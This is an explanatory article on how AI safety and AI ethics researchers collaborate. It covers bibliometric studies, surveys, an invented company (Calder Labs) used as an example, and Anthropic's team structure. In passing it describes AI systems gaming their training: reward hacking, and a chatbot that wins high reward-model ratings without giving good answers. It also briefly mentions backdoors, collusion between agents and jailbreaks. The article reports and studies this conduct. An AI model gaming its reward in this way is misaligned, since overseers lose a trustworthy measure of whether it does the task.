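# Workplaces where AI safety and AI ethics researchers work side by side

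## Who are AI safety and AI ethics researchers, and when do they share a workplace?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study how artificial intelligence can do harm. AI safety researchers work on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control involving capable AI systems, including catastrophes. AI ethics researchers study the fairness, accountability, transparency and social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use. Members of the two communities often distrust each other, and most ignore the other community in their writing. Some AI companies, government institutes and university centres nevertheless employ researchers from both.

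### The two communities

Safety researchers most fear a system that people cannot control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described machines far more intelligent than people as a threat to human survival, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, made that threat a priority. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the worry into an engineering agenda. The paper set out five problems: damage that a system does while pursuing its goal; "reward hacking", where a system scores well without doing the task; supervision of work too complex for people to check in full; trying new actions safely; and coping with situations unlike those in training. A typical project might train a model on a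 task with a flawed score, wait for it to exploit the flaw, and then look for a change in training that stops it. Much of this work belongs to alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue the goals and values its designers or users intend.

Ethics researchers tend to start from harm that somebody has already suffered. In *Gender Shades* (2018), a standard example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how accurately commercial software guessed people's gender from photographs across combinations of gender and skin type. When such software fails for some groups, a safety researcher would probably look for a badly specified objective. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose faces went into the training data, who bought the software and what a misclassified person can do about it. Ethics researchers therefore use product audits, interviews, legal analysis and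 research designed with the people affected, as well as a good deal of mathematics about what "fair" could mean.

The communities also publish in different places. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, both founded in 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an existing collection of papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, much of it preprints. Some topics appeared almost only in one field. Ethics papers covered software that manages workers and people who cannot appeal automated decisions, while safety papers covered hidden "backdoors" in models, collusion between AI agents and systems that improve themselves. Researchers in both fields worried about opaque models,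 unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

The labels "safety" and "ethics" are both loaded. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that reserving "safety" for human extinction implies that biased policing software is not a safety matter for the people it targets. "Ethics" is misleading too, because concern for people in the distant future is also a position in moral philosophy. Ethics research is often called "near-term", which is an odd description of work on problems like discrimination that will be around for decades. They also warn that the two camps are partly caricatures and that many researchers hold views that fit neither. Sorting staff into two groups will therefore always involve some error, and the people who fit these groups worst may be the ones who take jobs among the other side.

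### What they accuse each other of

The best-known complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, comes from ethics researchers. They say that money, talent and attention that go to an unlikely future disaster do not reach the people AI harms now, many of them in marginalised groups. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes and disputes, was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics add that companies benefit from talk of future disaster because it makes their products sound powerful and lets executives call for regulation of systems that do not exist yet while avoiding questions about copyright or surveillance.

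Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the argument as premises. Talk of extinction supposedly has four effects: it feeds hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates, it allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to legislate for future systems. A second premise holds that these effects distract from present harm. They find little support for either. Investment, they suggest, followed the success of ChatGPT, and executives had influence long before anyone discussed extinction. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, which is roughly the opposite of what the argument predicts. They do concede that some trade-offs are possible, for instance over whether cleaning bias out of training data deserves priority.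 (Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter for a pause in AI training, so this is not a neutral party's verdict.)

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online studies with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second study, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just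 short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. That drop did not recur in the larger third study.

This is decent evidence about what the public thinks after reading a few headlines, but it has little bearing on how a research director allocates next year's posts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats funding and institutional agenda-setting as open questions. A reader can worry about two things at once, so if the distraction argument holds anywhere, it probably holds inside an employer with a fixed budget, where a post that goes to an alignment researcher can't go to a fairness researcher.

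Safety researchers also object that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right and still leave an engineer with no idea what to change in a model or its training. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It is a fair criticism of some ethics work, but a lot of ethics work is useful to engineers, including proofs about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and "model cards", standard documents that describe what a model is for and where it fails.

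A more serious charge is that ethics researchers dismiss the larger danger without a proper argument. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that fixing today's algorithms while ignoring uncontrollable systems is like rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*, and that critics resort to ridicule, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect", instead of giving reasons. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, whose author formerly held a senior post at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues from ordinary risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. This reasoning is sound, but it does not settle how small a probability is too small, or how anyone would estimate it.

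Bristow and colleagues regard the likelihood of uncontrollable AI agents as arguably one of the root disagreements between safety and ethics researchers, and one that leads to quarrels about urgency, money and good faith. The two groups also differ in their values. Safety work leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work leans towards protecting those who are worst off now. Sharing an office doesn't remove either difference, but it might change whether researchers see each other's positions as honest judgements or as self-interest.

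In July 2023, Lazar and Nelson (2023) wrote in *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in *Science*, that major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current products. They wanted "sociotechnical" safety research, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that build, use and are affected by it. That November, Lazar helped to organise a two-day meeting at Stanford that brought safety researchers together to talk with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). The term "sociotechnical AI safety" has caught on, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left it out of their comparison because they found its meaning in practice unclear.

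### Four degrees of sharing

Talking for two days is very different from working together, and working arrangements vary considerably. For example, at Calder Labs, an invented AI company with 600 staff, Ana works on reward hacking and Joseph tests whether the company's chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in dialect.

At first, Ana and Joseph share only an employer. Ana's alignment team reports to the chief scientist. Joseph's responsible AI team (the usual company name for a team that works on fairness, privacy, transparency and product harms) reports to the head of product. Their lowest-ranking shared boss is the chief executive, and they may never meet. They already share a workplace in the broad sense of one employer or centre that has both kinds of researcher.

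Then Calder reorganises and moves both teams under a new vice-president for safety, so Ana and Joseph now share a reporting line. They keep separate managers and projects, but the vice-president sets both budgets and has to decide which team gets the next post.

A year later the vice-president puts them on one project, under one manager, to test a new model before release. They are now a mixed team. They see each other's work every week, and each depends on the other to finish.

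Finally they write a paper together, reporting that training the chatbot to avoid toxic language also made it worse at answering people who write in dialect. The problem is realistic, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote earlier work noting that methods for reducing toxic text can bias a model against marginalised groups.

The degrees do not always occur together. Ana could write a paper with a fairness researcher at a university without the two sharing an employer, and a mixed team does not guarantee mixed work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for arrangements in which one side handles fairness, the other handles alignment, and nobody asks how the pieces interact. Ana and Joseph could work that way for years at adjacent desks. Anyone can read a paper's author list, but outsiders rarely see a company's reporting lines, so the best numbers, such as Roytburg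 and Miller's finding that over 80% of collaborations stay within one community, measure shared papers and provide little information about the other three degrees.

### What would count as a change

If sharing a workplace matters, it should affect whom the employer hires, what its researchers study, or how hostile the two communities are to each other.

Calder's hiring would show a change if a larger share of its new researchers had a record in the less represented community, or in both, after the reorganisation than before, and if comparable companies showed no such rise. A job advertisement that mentions both fields is weak evidence, because it may not alter who gets the job.

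A change in research means that people take up questions they would otherwise have left alone. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data, ethics papers that did not engage with safety still drew 17% of their topic categories from it, and safety papers that did not engage with ethics drew 28% of theirs from ethics, so only a rise above the usual level counts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also graded how far papers combine the two fields, from 1 for work entirely within one field's framing to 4 for a problem definition, method or proposal that serves both. Ana's research would have changed if her papers moved from 1 to 3 or 4 after she joined Joseph, but not if she only added a polite paragraph about fairness to her introduction.

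Hostility is harder to identify. People can disagree without it, as when Joseph thinks extinction wildly improbable but still regards Ana as competent and honest. Two groups may also be quiet only because they ignore each other. A real decline in hostility would mean that the same people rate the other community's competence or good faith more highly than they used to, cite it more fairly, or become more willing to work with it. Shared topics are not enough to show this, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers attacking the other field borrow about as many of its topics as papers trying to bring the fields together.

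### The selection effect

If a survey finds that a mixed team is remarkably friendly, the team may have been friendly since its first day, rather than because its members worked together. That would be a selection effect, which is a difference caused by who chooses or is chosen to join a workplace rather than by working there.

Suppose 100 researchers rate their hostility to the other community from 0 to 10, and 80 answer 7 while 20 answer 2. A new mixed team then asks for ten volunteers, and nine come from the 20 who answered 2.

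| Group | Answer 2 | Answer 7 | Average hostility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed team | 9 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Everyone else | 11 | 79 | 6.4 |

The team is 3.9 points less hostile than everyone else, even though nobody has changed their mind. If the one hostile member then resigns, the team's average hostility drops to 2.0, again without anyone changing their mind. To distinguish changes in people's views from changes in who is on the team, a researcher has to measure the same people before and after they join, keep track of those who leave, and compare them with similar people who never joined. Random assignment to teams would be better. Where that isn't possible, a reorganisation like Calder's is useful because Ana and Joseph did not choose it.

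Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 safety and ethics researchers for *Studying People to Study AI*, asking about the value of research with human subjects. The interviewers acknowledge that people who agreed to take part were probably already engaged with such research, and ten of the 17 had some direct or related experience of it. The participants' enthusiasm may therefore not be typical of the field, just as mixed teams may not be.

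Hiring is the exception because the question there is who joins, so selection is the effect to measure. A workplace that attracts people who were already friendly to both sides has changed who is hired, even if it never softens anyone's opinion.

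## How much do the two communities work together now?

Safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers within their own community, and few of those papers discuss the other field at any length. Three studies have measured this. Roytburg and Miller traced who writes papers with whom, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified how papers in each field treat the other, and Bo and colleagues asked researchers how often they collaborate. None of them compared people who share an employer with people who don't, so their results cannot show the effect of a shared workplace. They do show that the two communities have little contact overall, which provides a baseline for judging a workplace like Calder Labs.

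### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover artificial intelligence or language technology in general, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or the security of machine learning. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". For each paper that matched a keyword, they used a language model to check from the title and abstract whether safety or ethics was the main topic. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

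The keywords also decided which side a paper was on. Each paper received a score:

score = safety keywords matched ÷ all keywords matched

Papers with a score of 1 counted as safety, those with a score of 0 as ethics, and those in between as mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Authors were scored the same way, based on all their papers. This method can handle thousands of papers, but it is crude. "Interpretability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics keyword, so a paper that uses both words counts as mixed even if its authors have never spoken to anyone from the other community. In a sample of 120, two human annotators agreed with over 90% of the language model's decisions about whether a paper was relevant, but they did not check whether papers were correctly classified as safety or ethics.

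Homophily is the tendency to work with people like oneself, measured here as the share of co-authorship links that stay within one community. Suppose four safety researchers and three ethics researchers have ten links: five between safety researchers, three between ethics researchers, and two between the communities. Eight of the ten links stay within a community, so overall homophily is 80%. The figure for each community is lower because a link between the communities counts once in the overall total but is included in both communities' totals. Five of the seven links involving safety researchers stay within their community, or 71%, as do three of the five involving ethics researchers, or 60%.

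Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of links overall stay inside a community, with figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall figure is high, because with two groups of roughly equal size, about half of all links would stay inside a community by chance.

It is less clear whom the figure describes. Roytburg and Miller restricted the network to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of these, 1,233 had only safety papers, 1,003 had only ethics papers, and 2,328, just over half, were mixed. How mixed authors are treated can change the answer a lot. Suppose Mei, a mixed author, joins the small network above and has written with three of the safety researchers and all three ethics researchers.

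| How Mei counts | Links inside a community | All links | Homophily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| As a safety researcher | 11 | 16 | 69% |
| As neither | 8 | 16 | 50% |

Roytburg and Miller do not say how they treated mixed authors, but we can partly infer it from their numbers. The three percentages are consistent to a tenth of a point if there are only two groups and every link joins members of those groups, so mixed authors were probably not a third group. The calculation also can't have left out all the mixed authors. An author with only safety papers and an author with only ethics papers can never have written a paper together, because that paper would have to score both 1 and 0. Without mixed authors, there would be no links between the groups, and homophily would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller most likely counted each mixed author as safety or ethics according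 to which keywords dominated.

Roytburg and Miller overstate the 83.1% when they describe it as collaboration between authors who focus exclusively on one field. It probably means that people who write mostly about one field co-author mostly with people who write mostly about the same field. When Ana and Joseph publish their paper on toxic language and dialect, both are likely to become mixed authors. Their link then counts as a crossing only if Ana's other papers keep her on the safety side and Joseph's keep him on the ethics side.

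Some of the homophily also comes from the method. A joint paper adds its keywords to each author's score, so co-authors would resemble each other somewhat even if they had been paired at random. For an author with two papers, a single joint paper may supply half of the score. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among authors and found that homophily was clearly higher in the real data. But shuffling also removes the resemblance that joint papers create, so the test can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from researchers' choice of co-authors.

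The large number of mixed authors, by contrast, overstates how many researchers work in both fields. Only about 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed, compared with 51% of those with two or more, partly because each further paper is another chance to match a keyword from the other list. The 51% figure therefore doesn't mean that half of the core researchers already work in both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship steps separate researchers. Co-authors are one step apart, and a co-author's co-author is two steps away. The two communities are slightly further apart than chance would put them, with 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is on average slightly easier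 to reach from the safety side than from within ethics. Part of the distance between the fields seems to come from ethics researchers working in small, scattered groups. At seven steps, the difference between cross-community pairs and the rest is no longer statistically significant.

The network leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, where safety researchers and companies publish a lot of their work, so it may miss some of the collaboration between people who share an employer. It also misses colleagues who read a draft or talk someone out of a bad experiment without becoming authors.

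### Do a few people hold the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people who link them. They took the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appear in 58.0% of these chains. If those people retired, the communities might lose touch.

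The comparison with shuffled labels makes the finding much less dramatic. When Roytburg and Miller assigned "safety" and "ethics" at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, because someone with a hundred co-authors connects almost any two researchers, however they are grouped. Only the remaining difference of about five percentage points, which is statistically significant, has to do with safety and ethics. In a second comparison, Roytburg and Miller kept each author's number of links but chose the partners at random, and the share fell to 38.3%. Researchers evidently depend more on hubs than they would in a random network, but this comparison does not show that the division between safety and ethics is the reason.

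The fragility test has the same problem. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1% carried none of the chains between the fields, whether the labels were real or shuffled. When they removed 50, the top 1% carried 13.2% of the chains with the real labels and 14.1% with shuffled ones.

The change in homophily is better evidence that well-connected authors matter. Homophily rose from 83.1% to 89.7% when Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, and to 90.7% when they removed 400. These authors must cross between the fields more often than others do. But 400 authors are almost 9% of the network, which is more than a handful.

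The preprint's abstract claimed that removing even a small number of authors or papers dramatically increases segregation. The abstract that Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026 drops that sentence but keeps the claim that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of bridging connections. That concentration is probably also mostly due to hubs, since the top 5% of authors carry 88.1% of the chains with real labels and 86.4% with shuffled ones.

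An employer can draw only a modest conclusion from its count of crossing links. If Calder hired one prolific researcher who already publishes in both fields, its count could jump without Ana, Joseph or anyone else changing whom they work with.

### How papers treat the other field

Researchers who don't write papers together can still read and respond to each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such exchanges in their collection of 3,555 papers, which they sorted into four "modes of engagement". In *radical confrontation*, researchers try to discredit the other field. In *disengagement*, they do not deal with its substance. In *compartmentalized coexistence*, each side pursues its own agenda and acknowledges the other only rhetorically. In *critical bridging*, researchers state where the fields disagree and look for problems they can still work on together.

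Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by integration, their 1-to-4 grade for combining the two fields, and by engagement, also graded from 1 to 4. An engagement score of 1 means the paper never addresses the other field, 2 means it mentions the field in passing, 3 means it seriously discusses the field's positions, and 4 means those positions are its central topic. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low. The researchers excluded 19 papers because no full text was available online.

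| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengagement makes up 95.4% of the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can only show that engagement is absent. A paper about training a robot arm not to hit people counts as disengaged if it never mentions ethics research, even though there may be no reason for it to. Most papers in any technical field probably don't mention work in neighboring fields. The 95.4% is useful as a baseline for how often engagement is absent, but it doesn't measure the share of researchers who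 are avoiding each other.

The scoring also fits the definition of coexistence poorly. To score 3 for integration, a paper has to argue that the two fields' concerns are connected, which is more than the polite acknowledgement the definition describes. Some of the 72 papers may therefore be closer to joint work than the label "coexistence" suggests.

Safety papers are more likely than ethics papers to mention the other field (40% against 25%), although the mention is usually superficial. Coexistence and bridging are also more common in safety papers. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely to be confrontational, for example by arguing that fears about loss of control presume abilities that deployed systems often lack. The differences in these three rare modes are statistically significant but involve few papers. Only 32 are confrontational, 26 from ethics and 6 from safety. The differences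 may also reflect where people argue. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from two conferences that welcome critical essays, but their collection leaves out forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers do much of their arguing. I expect much more confrontation from the safety side there.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a language model, assigned the scores from each paper's title, abstract and full text. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored the 172 papers that the model had put in one of the three rare modes, and 100 random papers from those it had classed as disengaged. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their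 own score if the reasons convinced them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, which is respectable, but the two sets of scores were no longer independent.

The 100 disengaged papers are also a small sample of more than 3,300. A check of that size could easily miss an error rate of 2 or 3%, which would add another 70 to 100 papers to the 163 that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in the rare modes. The broad result would hold, since disengagement would still be above 92%, but the split between coexistence, bridging and confrontation is much less certain.

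### Why the fields meet over values and not over robustness

Papers that engage with the other field cluster around a few topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 31% of bridging papers and 31% of confrontational papers deal with moal reasoning or the study of people's values, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. For reward modelling, the figures are 25%, 38% and 10%.

Reward modelling brings the two fields into contact but doesn't make them agree. A company asks people to compare pairs of answers from a chatbot. It trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model rates highly. At Calder, Ana would worry that the chatbot learns to get high ratings from the second model without giving good answers. Joseph would ask who the raters are, and what happens to an answer that most raters like and a minority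 finds insulting. Somebody has to settle Joseph's question before the training can start, because the method needs a way to combine the ratings. Researchers who bridge the fields try to improve that step, while those who confront safety work object to it and argue that contested values can't be added up into a single target.

By contrast, about 20% of disengaged papers propose ways to improve robustness, a system's ability to keep working when its input is unusual or when somebody tampers with it. None of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers does. A typical robustness study adds slight distortions to images and measures how often a classifier still labels them correctly. People already agree on the correct labels, so the researcher can finish the study without asking anyone about values. Short technical papers also have little space to discuss another field's positions, which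 may contribute to the difference.

Yet robustness has consequences that ethics researchers care about. The distortions may cause more errors for some groups of people than for others, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a mathematical result that it is harder to make learning both robust and private than to achieve either alone. They recommend systematic studies of how safeguards from the two fields interfere with each other. Such a study would suit a mixed team, since Ana could build the safeguard and Joseph could measure which groups it harms. It would also be a fairly demanding test of a shared workplace, because a joint paper on robustness would be unusual, while the fields already produce joint papers on questions like whose values a chatbot should follow.

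The pattern is similar but weaker for fairness. Between 42 and 50% of papers in the three rare modes mention discrimination as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But 18 to 25% of papers in the rare modes include methods for making systems fairer, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. People who engage with the other field therefore seem to adopt its concerns more readily than its methods, though the individual differences are not statistically significant.

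Model testing looks more promising. In a separate analysis of the 163 papers in the rare modes, also done with a language model, about three quarters of the papers from each field questioned what safety evaluations can prove or called for better evidence. Researchers in both fields raised the same complaint about validity. Ethics researchers objected that many benchmarks never define what they measure, and safety researchers found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true might be picking up something simpler, such as the word "not".

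Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of titles and abstracts year by year and found that the two fields have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. They warn that part of the recent change could come from researchers using the same AI tools to write. So if Calder's safety papers sound more like ethics papers in 2027 than they did in 2024, the reorganisation is not necessarily the reason.

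### What researchers report about collaboration

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, in addition to their 17 interviews. They grouped people by type of work instead of by community: 32 were technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 in governance and 10 "normative" (philosophers and other theorists). The technical group included alignment and interpretability, and the sociotechnical group included empirical work on fairness, so the categories only partly match safety and ethics. For example, a mathematician who proves theorems about fairness would probably count as technical.

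Technical researchers reported the least collaboration across these areas. They reported statistically significantly less than the sociotechnical and governance groups, while the normative group was too small to test. The gap is striking because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from attendees of the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a professional body that set out to bring the two communities together. These attendees are presumably more open to the other side than most. Bo and colleagues expect a broader sample to show even larger differences, which seems plausible, but they have no data on people who didn't attend.

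The survey also suggests that the two groups may see AI's risks similarly. Bo and colleagues asked everyone to rate the seriousness of four risks: programmers losing their skills; small languages dying out; biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring; and human extinction. They found no significant difference between the groups' ratings, and people in general rated both biased decisions and extinction as high. With about 30 people in each group, the survey could have missed a moderate difference. The groups differed more over method. Sociotechnical researchers rated studies of real people as more useful than computational tests or theoretical work, and technical researchers had the same preference, but less strongly.

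This matters because an alignment researcher would need a colleague with other training to study real people. Bo and colleagues asked how much various barriers had kept people from doing such studies, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a strong effect). Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of money 2.3, followed by access to participants (1.8) and a lack of collaborators or advisers (1.7). One interviewee lost a major grant and had to give up a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. These are barriers to one kind of research rather than to collaboration itself, but they suggest what a common employer could fix. Sharing an employer could make collaborators easier to find, which one of the philosophers described as a real difficulty. It would not make the studies cheaper, and Ana's manager could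 still prefer four benchmarks to one experiment with people.

Supervisors were another obstacle for junior researchers. One student's mentors opposed research with human subjects. Another student, whose adviser cared only about benchmarks and building more capable systems, planned to slip social questions into a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. These are only a few people's experiences, and respondents to Bo and colleagues' survey gave career worries a low average rating of 0.9. But they show that a person can have interested colleagues nearby and still be unable to work with them, because someone senior decides what counts as proper research.

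Most survey respondents worked at universities. Seven worked in industry and two in government, far too few to draw conclusions about collaboration in AI companies or government institutes.

The interviewees liked having IASEAI as a venue for both communities, but felt that it still leaned towards safety. One governance researcher attributed this to the safety groups' "money and presence", and a sociotechnical researcher thought that the attempts to bridge the two communities were superficial and had not quite worked in 2026. Roytburg and Miller, whose paper appeared in the association's proceedings, point out that its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. They would like joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both sides.

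## How do AI companies organise safety and ethics work?

Two leading AI companies changed who their safety researchers report to in 2026. In March, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put one of its safety teams into a new institute with social scientists and economists. In July, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, put its safety teams under an executive who is also responsible for research. Only Anthropic's change brought safety staff closer to people who study AI's social effects, but it did not include the alignment team.

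Whether such a change matters depends on each team's remit, its reporting line and its decision rights, meaning what it can approve, alter or stop. Companies usually publish remits, but they give less detail about reporting lines and very little about decision rights. It is therefore much easier to find out what a team studies than whether anyone has to follow its advice.

### Anthropic's separate teams

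Anthropic's nearest equivalent to an AI ethics team is Societal Impacts, which Anthropic says measures how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another. The researchers analyse large numbers of conversations and interview users, and their findings are supposed to lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and better products. The team is only a loose fit with AI ethics, because the description covers wellbeing, reasoning and relationships but leaves out discrimination and accountability, which many ethics researchers would put first. Joseph could probably study Claude's treatment of dialect there, but the team's remit doesn't require that work.

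Alignment influences the model more directly. Its researchers develop the methods, data and practice environments that train Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page. They also test for unexpected behaviour and work on the safety structures around the models. Ana's research on reward hacking would fit in easily.

The same team works on Claude's persona, the character that the model is meant to have, which involves ethical questions such as how frank Claude should be with a distressed user and when it should stay out of a political argument. Anthropic also uses "constitutional AI", a technique in which written principles guide a model's training and evaluation, and someone has to choose those principles. Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years studying the risks of advanced AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy,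 going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character and constitution. Since AI safety and AI ethics already tend to overlap on questions of values, this work would be a natural place for Anthropic's safety staff and social researchers to collaborate.

Anthropic's Safeguards team deals with misuse. The company asks people to attack its protections to find weaknesses, a practice called "red-teaming". One method is a bounty for outsiders who discover serious jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions). By 1 January 2027, Anthropic hopes to have an internal method, probably mostly automated, that outperforms the hundreds of bounty participants combined. Misuse counts as a safety problem, but a lot of it harms people now. Using a chatbot to write threats to a former partner, for example, concerns both safety and ethics researchers,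 so a Safeguards team has good reason to want both.

### The Anthropic Institute

On 11 March 2026, Anthropic announced that it was bringing together Societal Impacts, the Frontier Red Team and Economic Research in the Anthropic Institute. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do. For example, it had Claude search the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities and then tested whether Claude could exploit them, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the Institute as head of public benefit. It began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

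The Frontier Red Team is a safety team, and Societal Impacts is the closest thing Anthropic has to an ethics team. The two kinds of researcher therefore now share a reporting line, as Ana and Joseph did after Calder's first reorganisation. Anthropic said the Institute would have a staff of machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists, but it did not announce any project that would put members of the two teams under one manager.

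Anthropic did not list Alignment, Safeguards or Interpretability (which studies how models work internally) among the merged teams. This limits how much the Institute can improve relations between the safety and ethics communities. The safety researchers who joined it mostly study what models can do, while those who decide how to train them stayed outside, so Ana and Joseph would probably still have different bosses at Anthropic.

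That boundary seems awkward given the Institute's research agenda. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) set out four research areas: the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems "in the wild", and the use of AI to develop AI. The third includes what values AI systems express and how societies will shape their behaviour. If Clark's researchers found that Claude gave more cautious medical advice to people who write in poor English, they could publish the result, but they would need the cooperation of the people who train Claude to change its behaviour.

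Threats and resilience is a better prospect for joint work inside the Institute. Anthropic includes in this area both the misuse of AI and the damage that misuse could do to social cohesion. Fully assessing the threat of an AI-planned disinformation campaign, for instance, would need two teams. The Frontier Red Team could measure how well a model plans the campaign, and Societal Impacts could study whether it would change what people believe.

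Anthropic says the Institute belongs inside the company because researchers need close contact with the most advanced systems to do useful work, an argument it first made about safety. The argument is reasonable, since outsiders can't see most conversations with Claude, but for the same reason they have to trust Anthropic to publish unwelcome results. The company has promised to report candidly, and Societal Impacts has run a pilot that gave external researchers access to aggregate data on how people use Claude. Such a pilot lets outsiders investigate some questions themselves, though Anthropic still controls the data.

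Anthropic kept its Public Policy team, led by Sarah Heck, separate. That team works on subjects on which the company already has a position, such as export controls and model transparency. The separation should make it a little easier for Clark's researchers to publish work that doesn't help the company's lobbying. In August 2026, Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer, to manage relations with governments. He reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*.

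For one of the Institute's founding posts, Anthropic hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, to connect its economic research with model training and development. Anthropic announced no equivalent post for Societal Impacts. One person can carry findings between teams, but the arrangement is fragile if nobody else has that job.

There is little sign that the basic structure changed later that year. In November 2026, Anthropic's research site still listed Alignment, Interpretability, the Frontier Red Team, Economics and Societal Impacts as separate teams, each with its own publications. The *Economics* team's page linked to the Institute, but the Societal Impacts page did not mention it. Clark still led the Institute that month, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). The Institute therefore looks more like a layer of management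 above existing teams than a merger of their work, although the teams may cooperate more than their web pages suggest.

### How a Claude model reaches the public

Anthropic's descriptions of its teams give a rough picture of how a new Claude model gets from training to release. The Alignment team helps design the training. The Frontier Red Team tests whether the model can do anything dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Alignment also tests whether the model remains honest and harmless in a wide range of situations, and Safeguards tests whether users can get around the restrictions. These jobs depend on each other. For example, Safeguards has to know what the Frontier Red Team found, because a model that can write excellent malicious software needs stronger safeguards than one that can't.

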